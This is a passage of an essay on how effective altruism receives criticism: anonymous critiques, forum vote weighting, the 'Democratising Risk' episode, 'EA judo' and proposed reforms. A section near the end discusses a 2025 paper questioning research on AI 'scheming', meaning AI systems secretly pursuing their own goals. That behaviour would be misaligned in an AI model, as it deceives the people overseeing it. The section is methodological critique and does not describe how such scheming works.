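All this evidence is anecdotal, as Gooen says of his own essay, so it doesn't show how many people hold back. A survey would have to reassure people who are afraid to speak. One way is to have everyone toss a coin in private, answer yes if it lands heads, and otherwise say truthfully whether they have ever withheld a criticism out of fear. A yes then reveals little about any one person, because it may be due to the coin. If 60 percent answer yes, about 50 points come from people who got heads. The other 10 come from the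 half who got tails, so about 20 percent of people have withheld a criticism out of fear.

### Shallow and deep critiques

*Doing EA Better* (2023) is the best-known complaint about these burdens. About ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published it under the name ConcernedEAs. They wrote most of its more than 20,000 words before FTX collapsed. Nobody paid them for it, and most were living on insecure grants or using up their savings while they applied for more grants.

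ConcernedEAs distinguish shallow critiques of effective altruism from deep ones. A shallow critique suggests an adjustment within the movement's usual framework and vocabulary, such as rating a programme 12 percent higher. A deep critique suggests that a basic belief or practice is wrong, or criticises a prominent person. It may also read as if an outsider wrote it, or reflect different politics. The group loves how open effective altruists are to shallow critiques but thinks they strongly resist deep ones.

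According to *Doing EA Better*, people who make deep critiques risk a reputation for poor reasoning and for not being "value-aligned". In principle this phrase refers to the goal of doing the most good, but the piece says that in practice it means accepting a package of beliefs that includes longtermism and usually utilitarianism. Some critics therefore pretend to be deferential or slow, and ask questions that hint at an objection without stating it.

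The group's explanation for pseudonyms is mainly about money, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Work that effective altruists value is often hard to fund from anywhere else.
2. The few funders have similar backgrounds and opinions, and they know one another and the leading scholars.
3. They seldom fund deep critiques, and some grant-makers have publicly dismissed scientific work because its authors weren't value-aligned.
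4. Word of a heretical application would therefore spread, and the applicant might never get a grant from anyone in the movement.
5. So it is rational to keep quiet.

The first two steps fit what Transformer and Gooen describe. The third rests on the group's own observations. Funders might support few deep critiques because few people propose them or the proposals are weak. The fourth is a guess about what funders would do. The group names nobody who lost a grant over a critique, and it accepts that prominent funders were sincere when they said they valued a range of views.

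People use pseudonyms for other reasons too. A commenter who had written a deep criticism under a pseudonym said that the group's account didn't fit their case, and that spreading power more widely wouldn't have changed their decision to use one. The commenter wrote that critics might fear retaliation, rightly or wrongly, or might use pseudonyms because effective altruists, unlike most communities, take anonymous criticism seriously.

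*Doing EA Better* also objects to the way votes work on the Effective Altruism Forum. Established users' votes can count ten or even sixteen times as much as a newcomer's, and the site hides comments with very low scores. Suppose thirteen newcomers upvote a comment and two established users downvote it, with votes worth nine points each. The score is 13 − 18 = −5, and a new reader who sees that score and the total of 15 votes might assume that ten people disliked the comment and five liked it. Heavier votes for experienced users may keep out spam and organised campaigns, but they give the people with the most invested in the movement more power over what everyone reads. The system didn't prevent *Doing EA Better* itself from scoring 261 points.

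### What followed "Democratising Risk"

The group's main example of dissent harming the dissenter is what happened to Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Their paper "Democratising Risk" criticised the study of existential risk for lacking a rigorous and safe method. They argued that the field's dominant "techno-utopian approach" builds particular moral values into what looks like neutral analysis, and wanted the field to be more diverse and democratic.

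Cremer (2021) announced a co-written paper in the forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, and wrote that the two co-authors had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it. The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Many effective altruists judged the arguments fairly and improved them. Others accused the pair of bad intentions, and some senior scholars tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Many people thanked the pair privately but said they would never dare to write such a paper.

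These claims have very different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Cremer and Kemp published the paper, and forum users debated it at length | Public record |
| Senior scholars tried to stop them, and they lost friends and mentors | Cremer's first-hand account, without names |
| Funders would have punished them | Unknown; Cremer wrote, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted" |
| A deep critique drastically reduces anyone's chance of a grant | Inferred in *Doing EA Better* from this case and other signs |

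Several funders answered in the comments. William MacAskill said he was sorry the two had gone through this, and offered to help people find money for in-depth critical work. Another grant-maker promised not to hold the paper against its authors or their institutions in his funding decisions. A third wrote that whoever had warned the two about funders didn't speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, which makes smaller grants, said it was interested in funding critiques.

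These are good replies, but a funder who secretly resented critics would probably have written much the same. A large grant to a severe critic would be better evidence. Gooen points out that funders hardly ever criticise a project publicly and simply decline to fund it, so a rejected critic can't tell whether the criticism or the project was to blame. The people who pressed Cremer and Kemp not to publish were scholars guessing how funders would react, so critics can face pressure to stay silent even if every funder is sincere.

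Writing on the forum as CarlaZoeC, Cremer said that effective altruists had been kind to her since publication. Most of the harm had come earlier and in private, from people she worked with. But she also gave MacAskill a list of reforms and then emailed him practical steps for testing some of them. He said he was busy and would forward the message to his team, and she heard nothing more.

Some readers thought the paper wasn't very good. One complained that it covered too much, asserted points it should have argued for, and never mentioned how hard it would be to give future generations a say in a democracy. This reader blamed the polemical style for most of the hostility, and asked whether the threat to Cremer and Kemp's funding was real. Another replied that Cremer and Kemp didn't have to prove the dominant approach wrong to show that a lack of diversity does harm.

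The complaining reader also thought funders were entitled to drop people who consistently argue badly. That seems right, but the reader conceded that someone who accepts a field's assumptions will struggle to tell a good argument against them from a bad argument. A funder who tries to penalise only bad work could still penalise some of the best dissent.

### Whether sweeping or specific criticism hurts more

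Scott Alexander had already argued almost the opposite of *Doing EA Better*. In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, Alexander (2022) predicted that someone would accuse effective altruists of accepting only narrow critiques that flatter them, and Mowshowitz published a similar accusation while Alexander was still editing. Alexander thought the accusation was so predictable that people would believe it whether or not it was true.

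His main example comes from his own profession, psychiatry. The American Psychiatric Association's 2019 meeting had many sessions on the profession's racism and other deep failings, and he says most psychiatrists there would have cheerfully agreed with them. But the same psychiatrists may get offended if someone asks why they prescribe esketamine instead of ordinary ketamine for depression that has resisted other treatments. That question suggests that the particular doctor is failing patients and should do something about it, while an accusation against the whole profession blames nobody in particular.

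Alexander compares an essay that urged effective altruists to think less individualistically with Nuño Sempere's critique of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants. He could have guessed the essay's conclusion before reading it, couldn't name anyone who would lose status because of it, and didn't know what anyone should do about it. He couldn't have predicted Sempere's conclusion, but he could name people it would upset, and the remedy was obvious. The replies to Sempere were polite, though Alexander thought the critique had upset people.

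He also denies that large changes begin with sweeping criticism. Newton's theory of gravity came into doubt because its predictions of Mercury's orbit were slightly off, by about 40 arc-seconds a century. He suggests that a hundred complaints like Sempere's might reveal a broader fault in the movement that nobody could have found by looking for it directly.

As part of his evidence, he notes that a careful post by a community leader typically got 25 to 50 upvotes, while an attack on development aid based on randomised trials got 389. But an essay's upvotes show only that readers liked it, not whether its author's next grant application succeeded. Sempere's critique also won a prize in the 2022 contest, so harsh criticism can still be rewarded.

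The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because ConcernedEAs count criticism of prominent people as deep even when it is narrow.

| | Blames nobody in particular | Makes particular people look bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Raising a programme's rating by 12%: both expect a welcome | The criminal justice grants: both expect resistance, at least if the people are prominent |
| **Sweeping** | Thinking less individualistically: Alexander expects a welcome, ConcernedEAs expect resistance | Relying on Bankman-Fried's money: both expect resistance |

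The only real disagreement between the two accounts is about sweeping criticism that blames nobody. On both accounts, critics risk the most when they make a powerful person look bad, and these critics may have the most useful information.

### Deep critiques that fail, and "EA judo"

In February 2023 ConcernedEAs republished their passages on criticism as *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, and many commenters disagreed. One said the group seemed to assume that effective altruists reject anti-capitalist critiques because they are closed-minded, when the critiques might just be bad. Others asked whether the group also wanted more right-wing criticism. When someone asked for one good deep critique that hadn't had a fair hearing, another reader could suggest only the unrewarded contest entry on conflicts of interest, which the group had already used as its example.

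Another commenter thought the philosopher Alice Crary's essay "Against Effective Altruism", which accuses the movement of moral corruption, mostly took anti-capitalist criticisms for granted. The commenter couldn't think of any movement that would enthusiastically fund such an attack on itself, but still wanted effective altruists to explain clearly why Crary was wrong rather than dismiss her for "bad epistemics".

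The word "deep" is also hard to pin down, since it can refer to an essay's conclusion, target, tone or politics. The essay on interest rates that won $50,000 from Open Philanthropy could be called deep because it challenged a forecast behind much of the funder's spending, or shallow because it used a kind of economic reasoning familiar to the judges. If people call it shallow because it succeeded, the claim that deep critiques fail becomes true by definition. In a fair test, readers would rate the depth and quality of many essays without seeing the authors' names or the votes, and researchers would then compare how deep and shallow essays of similar quality had been received.

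Michael Nielsen, who won a prize in the 2022 contest, described another way deep criticism can fail, even though no one rejects it. He calls it "EA judo". Suppose a critic argues that economic growth would help poor countries more than mosquito nets. An effective altruist can reply that this is a claim about how to do the most good, which is what effective altruists want to discuss, so the critic has joined their debate. Nielsen thinks at least half of the outside criticism he hears is of this kind, and he considers the movement's ability to learn from it one of its most attractive features.

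The same reply works less well when a critic says that the movement's institutions can't live up to its principles. An effective altruist can always promise to improve and ask for evidence and a better alternative. But Nielsen argues that if the practical failures continue, the principles aren't working either. He compares the reply to communists and libertarians saying that a failed experiment wasn't the real thing. The critic isn't punished and may even be thanked, but the objection to the movement becomes advice for running it. This suits critics who want to improve the movement but will disappoint those who want no movement at all, though it's hard to see how any movement could satisfy the second group.

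### Critics who kept or lost their standing

Some severe critics have done well. The blogger behind Ineffective Altruism wrote under Gooen's post that effective altruists regularly invited the blogger to speak at their events because of the blog, often read its criticisms from start to finish, and reacted more openly than other highly educated communities the blogger belonged to. But the blogger had sometimes been frightened, and didn't want to speak for critics in other positions. People who run their own organisations may also have more freedom to dissent. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how AI models compute their answers, "misguided", and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers.

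Émile Torres fared much worse. According to Cremer, Torres and Kemp wrote a very early draft of what became "Democratising Risk", and she joined them in December 2020. She and Kemp later parted from Torres, mainly because they wanted a different tone and content, and because Torres had already published much of the draft as a short book. They also worried about how people would receive the paper. By early 2021, Cremer wrote, many effective altruists discounted anything attached to Torres's name. She thought many of Torres's arguments weren't rigorous enough but often contained something worth developing.

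Torres now calls the movement a dangerous cult. It is hard to say how much standing Torres lost for criticising it and how much for the tone or quality of the criticism. A few cases can't establish a general rule, particularly when they leave out people who kept quiet or left without explanation. But Cremer's account does show that dissenters can lose potential co-authors as well as reputation, because other people became reluctant to share a byline with Torres.

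### AI scheming and ape language

Critics have also questioned how close ties affect research results. In the 1970s, several teams reported that chimpanzees they had taught to sign were using something like language. Later study of recordings suggested that one of them, Nim, had mostly been copying his teachers. A 2025 paper quoted by Transformer warns that research on whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue their own goals, could repeat the mistakes of that period.

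The paper argues that researchers who are worried about AI may be prone to read rogue intentions into ambiguous behaviour. It adds that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers that claim to find scheming, and that these authors belong to a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon. The reporter Sigal Samuel wrote in Vox that the critics behind the paper wanted more rigorous research because they took the risks seriously.

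This criticism reflects on the judgement of identifiable people, so Alexander and ConcernedEAs would both expect it to sting. The Transformer article reports no reply from the researchers who study scheming, so it is evidence that critics spoke up, but not that the researchers engaged with the criticism or acted on it. The researchers' shared beliefs are a reason to check their results, not to think them false. Checking should be much easier than it was with chimpanzees, since another team with access to the same AI model can rerun an experiment in days. Yet none of the ten alignment papers that Navaie coded cited an independent replication.

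### Ways to make dissent cheaper

Anonymity is the remedy people have tried most, and it gets criticism published. Several anonymous entries won prizes in the 2022 contest, and *Doing EA Better* was widely read. But anonymous critics can't build a record under their own names, and readers can't easily check their stories. ConcernedEAs, for example, offered more detail about their experiences only where it wouldn't identify anyone.

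LessWrong and later the Effective Altruism Forum let readers vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it, so they can reward a good argument for an unpopular conclusion. One forum user objected to the idea because people would nearly always vote the same way on both. The sites could test this by checking how often the two scores differ. ConcernedEAs called the change an excellent step but not enough, since established users' votes still counted for more. They wanted one vote per person, separate agreement votes on posts as well as comments, and an option to sort comments by how controversial they are. Even if the two scores often differ, separate voting affects only what happens on the forum and doesn't protect dissenters from their employers.

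Paying critics independently would do more to address the risk to their jobs. ConcernedEAs proposed setting up a separate foundation within 12 months to investigate effective altruism, with its own donations and a guaranteed minimum budget. They also suggested that institutions hire known critics for a year to write long critiques. Offers like MacAskill's are easier to arrange but leave critics dependent on the people they criticize. Subscriptions avoid that problem, but readers who pay for attacks on effective altruism may not want to hear that it got something right. Torres, who relies on subscriptions, wrote in September 2026 that 97 more paying subscribers would cover the year's bills.

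Outside reviewers help if they don't need the field's approval. Peer review at a university conference or journal offers some of this independence, but many safety researchers avoid it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Overworked reviewers also increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. The field's own alternative, the Alignment Forum, isn't very independent. To join this offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. A funder could instead pay outside specialists to review important papers within a few weeks, and agree beforehand to publish their reviews.

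None of this gets a criticism to the person who can act on it. ConcernedEAs asked institutions to set up, within six months, a definite route from red-teaming to decisions. They also wanted organisations that commission research to say in advance how they would respond to each possible result. Finally, they proposed a yearly meeting where members vote on their main worries and the central organisations promise beforehand to address the top ones. GiveWell already does part of this with a public log of changes, which credits the critics of its deworming estimate. If MacAskill's team had kept such a log, Cremer could at least have seen, after he forwarded her email, whether anyone had read her proposals and why they went no further.
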